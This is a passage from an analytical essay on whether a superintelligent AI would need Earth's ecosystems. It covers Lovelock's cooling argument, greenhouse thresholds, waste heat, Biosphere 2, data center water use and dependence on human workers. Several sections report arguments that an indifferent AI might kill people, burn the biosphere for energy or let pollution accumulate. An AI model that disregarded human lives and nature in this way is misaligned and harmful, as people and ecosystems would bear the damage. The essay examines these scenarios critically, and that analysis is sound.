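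If losing plants halved the rate, carbon dioxide would have to triple to restore it, and the Earth would warm by about 5°C. If the rate fell to a tenth, carbon dioxide would have to rise about fortyfold, to 11,000 parts per million, and the Earth would warm by about 16°C. Across these two cases, the average temperature would be between 20 and 31°C. That is well below 47°C, but 31°C is probably too low, because each doubling of carbon dioxide may cause more warming as the planet gets hotter.

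The second step is partly right. A lifeless Earth would probably be much warmer, though most of this change would take hundreds of thousands of years. Dead forests and soils would release their carbon much sooner, and sinking dead plankton would no longer carry carbon into deep water. A machine would have reason to prevent that, unless it had another way to remove the carbon.

### Is 47°C the point of no return?

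The Earth could lose its oceans in two ways. In a moist greenhouse, water vapor reaches the upper atmosphere, sunlight splits it, and the hydrogen escapes into space, so the oceans slowly disappear. In a runaway greenhouse, the air holds so much vapor that the planet can radiate only a limited amount of heat into space, however hot the surface becomes. If the planet absorbs more than that limit, it keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,100°C.

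In most models, a moist greenhouse starts at an average temperature of 67 to 77°C, but Lovelock's lower figure has some support. *The Moist Greenhouse is Sensitive to Stratospheric Temperature* (2018) puts the threshold at 67°C if the upper atmosphere is cold but at only 36°C if it is considerably warmer. *The effect of high nitrogen pressures on the habitable zone* (2020) also assumes a warmer upper atmosphere in one test, in which a runaway begins near 47°C. But when Leconte, Forget and colleagues simulated the whole atmosphere in three dimensions in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), its upper part stayed cold and dry, which counts against the lower thresholds.

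In *The Runaway Greenhouse*, Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain that a runaway starts when a planet absorbs more sunlight than its atmosphere can radiate to space, and that temperature is not really the trigger. (Watson also helped build Daisyworld.) The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, and a very wet atmosphere can radiate at least 285. More carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter but does not increase the heat the planet has to get rid of. They conclude that carbon dioxide alone almost certainly cannot cause a runaway, but they cannot completely rule it out because scientists know little about clouds and humidity in such hot air.

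They are less reassuring about a moist greenhouse. In an older model they cite, slightly more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide was enough to start one. The calculation above reached that level in the case where plants made the largest difference. Lovelock thought it "very unlikely" that the whole Earth would get anywhere near 47°C in the imaginable future.

### How much heat machines can bear

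Lovelock told Powell that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate more than about 50°C. His experimental evidence came from human skin. In the 1940s, he and a colleague burned their own skin to find out when heat destroys its cells. A copper rod at 50°C caused a burn in one minute, while cooler rods caused none in five minutes.

Silicon withstands far more heat than skin does. Manufacturers commonly rate industrial chips for surroundings of up to 85°C, and many chips for cars up to 125°C. NASA engineers have run simple circuits made of silicon carbide, a tougher material, for weeks at about 460°C, the surface temperature of Venus. Data center operators usually supply much cooler air, at 18 to 27°C, because cooler chips last longer and waste less power, although some servers accept air at 45°C.

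An AI could also use energy to cool its computers. In theory, moving heat from a room at 27°C to outside air at 47°C takes at least 7 percent or so as much energy as the heat moved, which is the 20-degree difference divided by the room's temperature of 300 degrees above absolute zero. Real refrigerators might need 25 or 30 percent. Computing on a planet averaging 47°C would therefore take more energy, but it would still be possible. No computer that anybody knows how to build would survive a runaway greenhouse at 1,100°C. Machines would have a strong reason to avoid that, but much less reason to keep the Earth at the temperature people like.

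Machines might even prefer a colder planet. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, cutting carbon dioxide to 11 parts per million under today's sun lowers the average temperature to about −8°C. That would make data centers cheaper to cool, but it would also starve most plants, because the most common kind, which accounts for at least 70 percent of plant growth on land, needs roughly 30 to 100 parts per million. Lovelock assumed that a planet cool enough for machines would also suit forests, but that isn't necessarily true.

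### Sunshades and a new orbit

Lovelock said in BBC Science Focus's *James Lovelock* that machines could cool the planet themselves by putting up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and that such projects would be well within their abilities. This weakens his argument considerably, because machines would need life to cool the planet only until they had built the mirrors.

Goldblatt and Watson describe a plan to place millions of small sunshades at a point between the Earth and the sun, where they would block 1.8 percent of the light. By the formula above, that would cancel about 215 million years of brightening. Each shade would last only decades, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. This is a serious objection for people, because a war or a depression could interrupt the work, but the work might be routine for a machine economy able to maintain itself.

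Other methods would last longer. Machines could steer an asteroid repeatedly past Jupiter and the Earth so that it gradually pulled the Earth into a wider orbit. Haqq-Misra and Wolf also mention removing material from the sun so that it burns more slowly. These schemes are far beyond present engineering, but machines would have hundreds of millions of years to work on them. In the nearer term, machines could remove carbon dioxide without plants by grinding up silicate rock and spreading it.

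For a while, forests and plankton would probably still take fewer resources than the alternatives, because they already exist and maintain themselves. An AI that was unsure whether its mirrors would work might also keep them as a backup. These reasons give some support to Lovelock's "initially at least". But India's vultures also disposed of carcasses more cheaply than machines would have, and their population still collapsed. An AI might also want the land that forests occupy for other things.

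### When the machines are the heaters

Machines could cause the heating that Lovelock expected them to prevent. Nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat. If that energy comes from nuclear power or fossil fuels, the heat adds to the total that the Earth has to radiate into space. Carbon dioxide does not add to that total, so a large enough machine economy could start a runaway greenhouse even though carbon dioxide probably cannot.

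Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that today's waste heat averages about 0.04 watts per square meter over the planet. With 240 watts per square meter of absorbed sunlight and an average temperature of 288 kelvins (15°C), their formula for the warming becomes 288 × [(1 + *Q*/240)^¼ − 1], where *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square meter. The table applies this formula to larger economies. The last column is based on the 70 percent yearly growth in output from the *AI 2040* scenario and the assumption that energy use would grow as fast.

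| Waste heat per square meter | Share of absorbed sunlight | Compared with today's | Warming | Years away at 1% growth | Years away at 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 watts | 1% | 60 times | 0.7°C | 410 | 8 |
| 24 watts | 10% | 600 times | 7°C | 640 | 12 |
| 45 watts | 19% | 1,100 times | Possible runaway | 710 | 13 |

The formula is simple and probably underestimates the warming. For 1.2 watts it gives 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The dates are more reliable than the temperatures, because with steady growth a large error in the limit changes the dates only slightly. Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth of 1 percent a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

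Some estimates are much more alarming. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) calculates, as an example of how to use such agents, when data centers alone would add 60 watts per square meter. Extending recent growth gives 2031, or 2035 without one of the data points. Data centers would then use about 30,000 trillion watts, roughly 1,500 times as much power as the whole world uses now. Nobody could build that many power stations in five years, so such extrapolations mean little. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the limit too high, at an average surface temperature of 100°C, since most life would have died long before then.

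Solar power heats the planet less, because dark panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the Earth would have reflected. The Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight. If panels reflected 10 percent, they would have to cover about two thirds of the planet to add 45 watts per square meter, by Balbi and Lingam's formula. An AI that used solar power and cared only about avoiding a runaway greenhouse effect could therefore cover most of the world's land and a good part of its oceans.

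An AI could also move its computers into space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls this the obvious long-term solution but notes that rocket launches would add heat at first. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) questions this because launches take so much energy and computers in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 900 watts per square meter from its two sides, so a data center using a billion watts would need a little over a square kilometer of radiator. That is a lot to launch from Earth, but it would be much less of an obstacle for machines that could build the panels on the Moon.

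If machines did need a cool planet, they would have a reason to limit their own heat. A single AI in charge of everything might do so, but several competing AIs would face the same problem as Hardin's herders, since each would get the full benefit of its own factories and suffer only part of the harm from the heat it produced.

### How much life would stay

If Lovelock was right and machines had no good substitute for life as a way to cool the Earth, they would need plankton, which take up carbon and carry some of it into deep water. They would also need forests and soils, which store carbon and help dissolve rocks. Together these cover much of the planet, so the argument would justify protecting a far larger area than Tobago's ridge or the land around New York's reservoirs.

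A need for a cool planet would give machines little reason to keep most species, including the snail darter and the panda. They could manage with whichever plants and plankton removed carbon best, much as farmers need only a small share of wild bee species to pollinate their crops. They might also breed or engineer plants that removed carbon better than any wild species.

The argument also does not obviously protect people. The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*, by the environmentalist Herbert Girardet, quotes Lovelock's prediction that machines will be "eager to maintain our species as collaborators". Girardet doubts it and points to AI's growing demand for energy. When BBC Science Focus asked what people would contribute, Lovelock said that their function was more "on the intelligence level" than on the metabolic one. But intelligence is what machines far more intelligent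 than people would need least from them. The machines might also notice that people are now warming the planet.

The London Review of Books likewise sees no clear reason the machines would need humans to control the climate, and asks whether they would keep humans around out of nostalgia. Lovelock similarly thought the machines might put live humans on display, and compared this to Londoners going to Kew Gardens to look at the plants.

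## What else an AI would need from ecosystems

Living systems supply more than a cool planet. From 1991 to 1993, eight people in the Arizona desert tried to get food, air and clean water from a sealed building called Biosphere 2. Its founders, who counted the Earth as the first biosphere, built a small rainforest, a savanna, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm under 3.15 acres of glass and steel.

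### Eight people under glass

Over 16 months the oxygen in the building fell from 20.9 to 14.2 percent of the air, leaving people about as much oxygen to breathe as they would get at an altitude of 4,000 meters. *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar* traces the drop to organic matter in the soil, which used up oxygen as it broke down and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants could have turned the carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed it, forming calcium carbonate. The managers had to pump in oxygen in January and August 1993.

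The farm was one of the most productive in the world for its size, yet it supplied only 83 percent of the crew's food. The crew were constantly hungry, lost an average of 16 percent of their weight, and in late 1992 began eating stored seed grown outside. Almost all the pollinating insects died, along with most of the vertebrate species, while cockroaches and ants multiplied.

The building cost about $200 million, which Do the Math's *Biosphere Theatrics* (2025) calculates as about $35,000 per person per day. It also used an average of 700 kilowatts from generators, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*. That is about 88 kilowatts per crew member, or roughly what 70 American homes use.

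In 1996, after Columbia University had taken over research at Biosphere 2, the population biologist Joel Cohen and the ecologist David Tilman wrote that nobody yet knew how to engineer the life-supporting services that ecosystems provide for free. A second crew had done better in 1994, growing all its food and needing no extra oxygen, but it stayed for only six months. That was a weak test, because at the first crew's rate of loss, oxygen would have fallen only to just over 18 percent in that time.

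Biosphere 2's trouble was partly its size. The Earth's atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and eight billion people breathe in about 2.5 billion tonnes a year. That supply would cover their breathing for nearly half a million years, so if plants stopped making oxygen, people would starve long before they suffocated. Biosphere 2 had no such reserve, so a small imbalance between soil and leaves became dangerous within months.

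The builders also wanted miniature ecosystems to do the work, which is harder than replacing nature with machines. Astronauts on the International Space Station get much of their oxygen by splitting water with electricity, but their food still comes from Earth.

Jacobs, Zhang and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Cohen and Tilman's in *Are Ecosystem Services Replaceable by Technology Yet?* (2025). They consider food and water partly replaceable, flood control and water purification replaceable at a higher cost, and soil formation and nutrient cycling almost irreplaceable. They used a language model to sort nearly 60,000 papers on technology that imitates living things. Only 2.5 percent of the papers that dealt with an ecosystem service concerned pollination, soil formation or nutrient cycling.

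That count probably understates what engineers can do, because the search left out technology that does not imitate nature. For example, factory-made nitrogen fertilizer, which chemists developed without copying plants, replaces part of the natural nutrient cycle on an enormous scale. Still, Jacobs and colleagues are right that people could not replace all these services today, though an AI would have to replace only the ones it needed.

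### What a data center uses

A data center makes almost no direct use of the goods and services that Daily, Alexander and colleagues list in *Ecosystem Services*, such as seafood, timber and fertile soil. It needs electricity, spare parts and cooling.

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Very little of that electricity comes from living things, though coal and gas are the remains of organisms that died millions of years ago.

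Smelters make the silicon for computer chips by heating quartz with carbon, and many use charcoal and wood chips as well as coal. An AI that wanted more computer chips would therefore have some use for trees at present. But a plantation could supply the wood, and smelters can get most of their carbon from coal or coke instead.

Water is the ecosystem service that data centers most obviously share with people. Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. The world figures below are estimates by the consultancy Rystad Energy, published in The Straits Times' *AI data centres are less thirsty now, tech giants say*. The US figures come from Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026).

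| Water consumed by data centers | Billion liters a year |
|---|---|
| World, for cooling, 2025 | 222 |
| World, for cooling, 2030, if companies do nothing to limit it | 644 |
| United States, on site, current estimates | 64–72 |
| United States, on site, 2030 | 227–416 |
| United States, through the electricity they used, 2023 | 799 |

The world total for 2025 is about what New York City uses in two months. The water used to generate the electricity is harder to estimate. In the United States it has been about 12 times the amount used on site, but for Google the ratio is nearer three, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Data Centers Use Far More Water Than Most Tech Giants Report*. Much depends on the power source, since coal and nuclear plants need a lot of water while wind and solar need almost none. An AI that ran on solar panels could avoid most of this water use.

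An AI could also cool itself with very little water. Evaporating a liter removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the heat from 485 terawatt-hours this way would take more than 700 billion liters. Data centers used 222 billion, so most of their heat already leaves by other routes.

In a closed loop, the same liquid circulates past the chips and releases its heat to the outside air. Chilling the liquid usually takes more electricity. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, reduces the electricity needed by letting the liquid enter the servers at 45°C, whereas most closed loops ran at about 32°C in 2024. Ordinary fans can often cool the warmer liquid, though a site in a hot climate may still need chilled air or evaporation. Nvidia says this can almost eliminate water use at some sites.

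Even an AI that preferred evaporative cooling would not need a river fed by a healthy forest, because it could desalinate seawater. Desalinating a cubic meter takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, desalinating all the cooling water that data centers used in 2025 would have taken less than a terawatt-hour, or under 0.2 percent of their electricity. Pumping it inland would take more energy. The price of desalination sets a very low limit on what a watershed is worth to an AI, just as the price of a filtration plant limits what New York City should pay to protect its reservoirs.

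Data center companies now save water mainly because of pressure from their neighbors. Two thirds of the data centers built in the United States since 2022 are in areas already short of water, and nearly all of them draw on town supplies. In the first three months of 2026, local campaigns led developers to cancel 20 projects worth $41 billion. Shaolei Ren, an engineer quoted by The Straits Times, says that water is too cheap for cost alone to matter much, so the incentives have more to do with public relations. The machines themselves hardly need the water, so an AI that did not have to answer to the people who drink it would face much less pressure to save it.

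### Workers who have to eat

Present-day AI depends on ecosystems mainly because it depends on people. Miners dig up quartz, technicians run chip factories, and line crews restore power after storms. These people need food, drinkable water and a tolerable climate, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have reason to protect those things. The environmental lawyer Dan Farber makes this point in Legal Planet's *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, noting that AIs might want to prevent pollution that made their human workers ill.

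A single AI in charge of the world's industry would be better placed to protect farmland than Mao was, because it would meet all four conditions for restraint. It would know that it depended on people, have no substitute for them yet, benefit from their work and be able to plan ahead.

But meeting this need would require preserving only a small part of nature. Suppose the AI's supply chain required ten million workers, each fed by a fifth of a hectare of cropland, about the world average. They would need 20,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of New Jersey. Including their families, doctors and teachers might increase that tenfold, to about the area of Nebraska. Nearly all of it would be farmland, and the workers' other needs, such as clean water, would not require much wilderness either.

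Needing workers is also no guarantee of treating them well. Tobago's planters could not have grown sugar without laborers, and they enslaved them.

This dependence would end once robots could do every essential job in the supply chain, including those in the factories that make robots. An AI that could mine, smelt and build but not repair a transformer would still need an electrician. But it would not need many, so the number of people it had reason to look after would shrink long before robots could do every job. A stockpile of spare parts could let it manage for years without the last few workers.

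Estimates of when this might happen are mostly guesses. In the *AI 2040* scenario, robots do most, though not all, of the work by 2036. The IEA reports that advances in AI now allow broader automation of industrial design and production, and that venture capital for such work nearly doubled in 2025. But software is improving faster than the industry that supports it can expand. The IEA also reports shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and the memory used in AI chips, and expects the memory shortage to last through at least the end of 2027.

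The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, and the number was growing by about 9 percent a year. If an independent machine economy needed 500 million robots, reaching that number at that rate would take 54 years. If the number of robots instead grew as fast as the economy in *AI 2040*, about 70 percent a year, it would take less than nine. The time needed therefore depends heavily on whether robots start building robots. Neither figure is a forecast, partly because most robots today are arms that repeat one task and could not replace an electrician.

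### Living things as a store of data

An AI with no workers to feed might still want to learn from living things. Farber argues that data become more valuable to those who are better at using them, just as oil became more valuable once people had engines to burn it in. A coral reef contains the DNA of thousands of species, along with evidence of how that DNA builds bodies and how those bodies interact. An AI might find useful chemistry there, or learn something about complex systems that would help it improve its own design. Even an AI with no immediate use for the reef would be foolish to destroy data that might be useful later. Farber offers this as a thought experiment and says the argument assumes only that the AI is very intelligent.

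Congress heard a similar argument about unknown cures in 1973, but Farber's version is stronger in one way, because a superintelligence could get far more out of a species than a drug company can. But intelligence can also make a natural resource less useful, as better chemistry made whale oil nearly worthless while making petroleum more valuable. An AI that could fully understand a snake's venom might also be able to design a better molecule without the snake.

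One participant in an online discussion estimated that ecosystem services need perhaps 1 to 10 percent of species, but thought that half or more of all species might be worth having as training data for models of genes and proteins. Evolution has tested an enormous number of proteins, and biologists can already recognize the ones that prevent freezing partly because several unrelated species have similar ones. Medical researchers could also learn from whole animals, such as how hibernating bears avoid metabolic disease or how axolotls repair their organs.

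Much of this library would be useful only to something with a body. An AI has no organs to repair and no cataracts to prevent, so it would have this reason to care about bears and axolotls only while it had human patients. It might still want enzymes for industry or materials as tough as spider silk.

An AI could also keep the information without keeping much of nature. If each of 8.7 million species has a genome of a billion letters, and each letter takes two bits to store, one genome per species would fit into about 2.2 million gigabytes, or 73 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Storing the genomes of a thousand individuals of every species would take a thousand times as much space, which one large data center could provide. The person who proposed the library conceded that small populations would be enough, and that nobody would need even those after learning everything they could from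 them.

A critic in the same discussion replied that wild populations keep evolving, so they produce information that no sample taken today can contain. A genome also contains little information about what an animal learns from its mother, or which fungus lives on the roots of which tree. An AI would need some living forest to study those things.

An AI that wanted to learn from ecosystems would not need to preserve all of them, because it would learn less from the hundredth similar forest than from the first. If it recognized 500 types of ecosystem and kept ten reserves of 1,000 square kilometers for each, it would set aside 5 million square kilometers, a little over 3 percent of the world's land. This would save many more species than protecting ecosystems only for cooling water, though small reserves tend to lose species over time. The AI would keep the reserves only if it valued the knowledge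 more than whatever else it could do with the land.

### Machines that do not eat other creatures

The science journalist Andréa Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, gives a broader reason for an AI to preserve other minds and living systems. People are heterotrophs, which must consume other living things to survive, and she thinks this has taught them to see the world as a contest that somebody must lose. An AI has no such need. She argues that if it were free of human habits, it would probably find that its goals depended on those of other intelligent systems, and would negotiate with them instead of dominating them. She finds signs of intelligence in trees, slime molds and single cells, so the argument could apply to far more than people.

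Morris cites the work of Lynn Margulis, Lovelock's partner on the Gaia theory, as a precedent for such cooperation. She championed the idea that the mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria that moved into a larger cell. The two have cooperated for more than a billion years. But mitochondria have lost nearly all their genes and can no longer live on their own, and it isn't clear that people or other animals should hope for a similar outcome.

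Plants are a problem for her argument because they do not eat other creatures either. They live on sunlight, water and air, but they kill one another by taking the light. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight first filled the air with oxygen and probably poisoned much of the life around them. A machine that ran on solar panels would compete for space and light as plants do, and it would gain from cooperating with a forest only if the forest provided something useful in return.

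### The biosphere as fuel

Nate Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use living things even if it could get much more energy elsewhere. It could burn forests and animals for energy to achieve its goals sooner. It could take energy from both the biosphere and the sun, as long as the energy was worth the effort of collecting it. Soares recalls, though he had not recently checked the figure, that a square meter of biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to it in a day.

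His figure is about right. The world's plants have a dry mass of roughly 900 billion tonnes, and each tonne releases about 18 billion joules when it burns. Burning them all would release as much energy as the land receives from sunlight in about seven days, or as much as humans use in around 26 years. A power station would turn perhaps a third of this into electricity. Solar panels covering the same land would produce as much electricity in about 12 days. Panels replacing a dense tropical forest would take roughly two months to match the electricity from burning it.

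The fuel is therefore worth collecting, but it holds far less energy than the sunlight would provide, so an AI would want the ground under a forest more than the trees. Living things are also a minor source of materials. Seawater holds more than 80 times as much carbon as all the world's plants, and rocks hold nearly all the metals.

Soares also points out that an AI could destroy the biosphere without touching it, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors. His other reason for expecting an AI to kill people is that they might build a rival AI, but that would give it no motive to harm whales or mosses.

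Such an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth, because the planet receives less than one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a very slight fondness for nature would be enough. Some people think an AI trained on human writing might pick up such a fondness, since many people value conservation and conservation is a fairly simple goal. Soares replies that making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly.

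In an online debate about whether nature would survive an AI that had killed everyone, one writer put the chance below 0.1 percent and another put it at about 1 percent. The second writer raised that to tens of percent if the AI kept a small number of people alive. These are subjective estimates, but both writers evidently expected the fate of wild nature to depend on what the AI cared about, not on whether it needed food or clean water.

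### Conditions that suit machines

Some writers go further and argue that machines would do better in conditions that kill living things. Factories make chips with intense heat and toxic chemicals, and finished chips work best when they are cool and dry. On this view, an AI's intentions matter less than they seem to, because machines whose side effects happened to make their surroundings better for machinery would last longer and spread more, until the whole planet suited them.

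There is some evidence for the premise. In 2018 Microsoft sank a container of 864 servers off the Scottish coast after filling it with dry nitrogen. The servers failed at about one eighth the rate of similar ones on land, and the engineers suspected that the absence of oxygen, moisture and people helped.

But Microsoft got these conditions by sealing a container, which takes far fewer resources than removing the oxygen from an entire atmosphere. A chip factory is something like Biosphere 2 in reverse, a small enclosure that keeps nature out. Machines could also move to space, although proponents of the argument answer that some would always stay behind, like a few members of an invasive species. Another critic objects that people often resist strong incentives, and engineers might build machines that do too. The argument shows that machines could tolerate a ruined planet without showing that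 they would ruin it on purpose.

Pollution is the more plausible danger. People limit what factories release partly because they have to breathe the air and drink the water. An AI without human workers would limit pollution only when the waste damaged its equipment, so poisons could build up far beyond what most animals can survive.

An AI would lose its need for food, and most of its need for waste to be broken down, when robots replaced its last human workers. The other needs in the table below would end at different times, if at all.

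| Service | Why people need it | What an AI would need | How long | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, including pollination, pest control and fertile soil | To eat | Food for its workers | Until robots replace them | Robots |
| Fresh water | To drink, wash and grow crops | Cooling, chip-making and water for its workers | As long as it makes chips or cools with water | Closed loops, air cooling, desalinated seawater |
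| Oxygen | To breathe | Air for its workers and for burning fuel | Until it has robots and other sources of power | The oxygen already in the air, solar and nuclear power |
| Breakdown of waste | To avoid disease and poisoning | Healthy workers, equipment that does not corrode | Mostly until robots replace the workers | Treatment plants, sealed buildings |
| Flood and erosion control | To protect homes and fields | Protection for dams, cables and factories | As long as it has equipment in exposed places | Walls, higher ground |
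| Timber and fiber | To build, burn and make paper | Some of the carbon for smelting silicon | Until smelters change their methods | Coal, coke |
| A cool climate | To survive and grow food | Cheaper cooling and no runaway greenhouse | As long as it stays on Earth | Mirrors, machines that remove carbon |
| Genetic information | To develop medicines and crops | Chemistry and designs worth copying | Until it has recorded them or can design better ones | Stored genomes, captive populations, small reserves |
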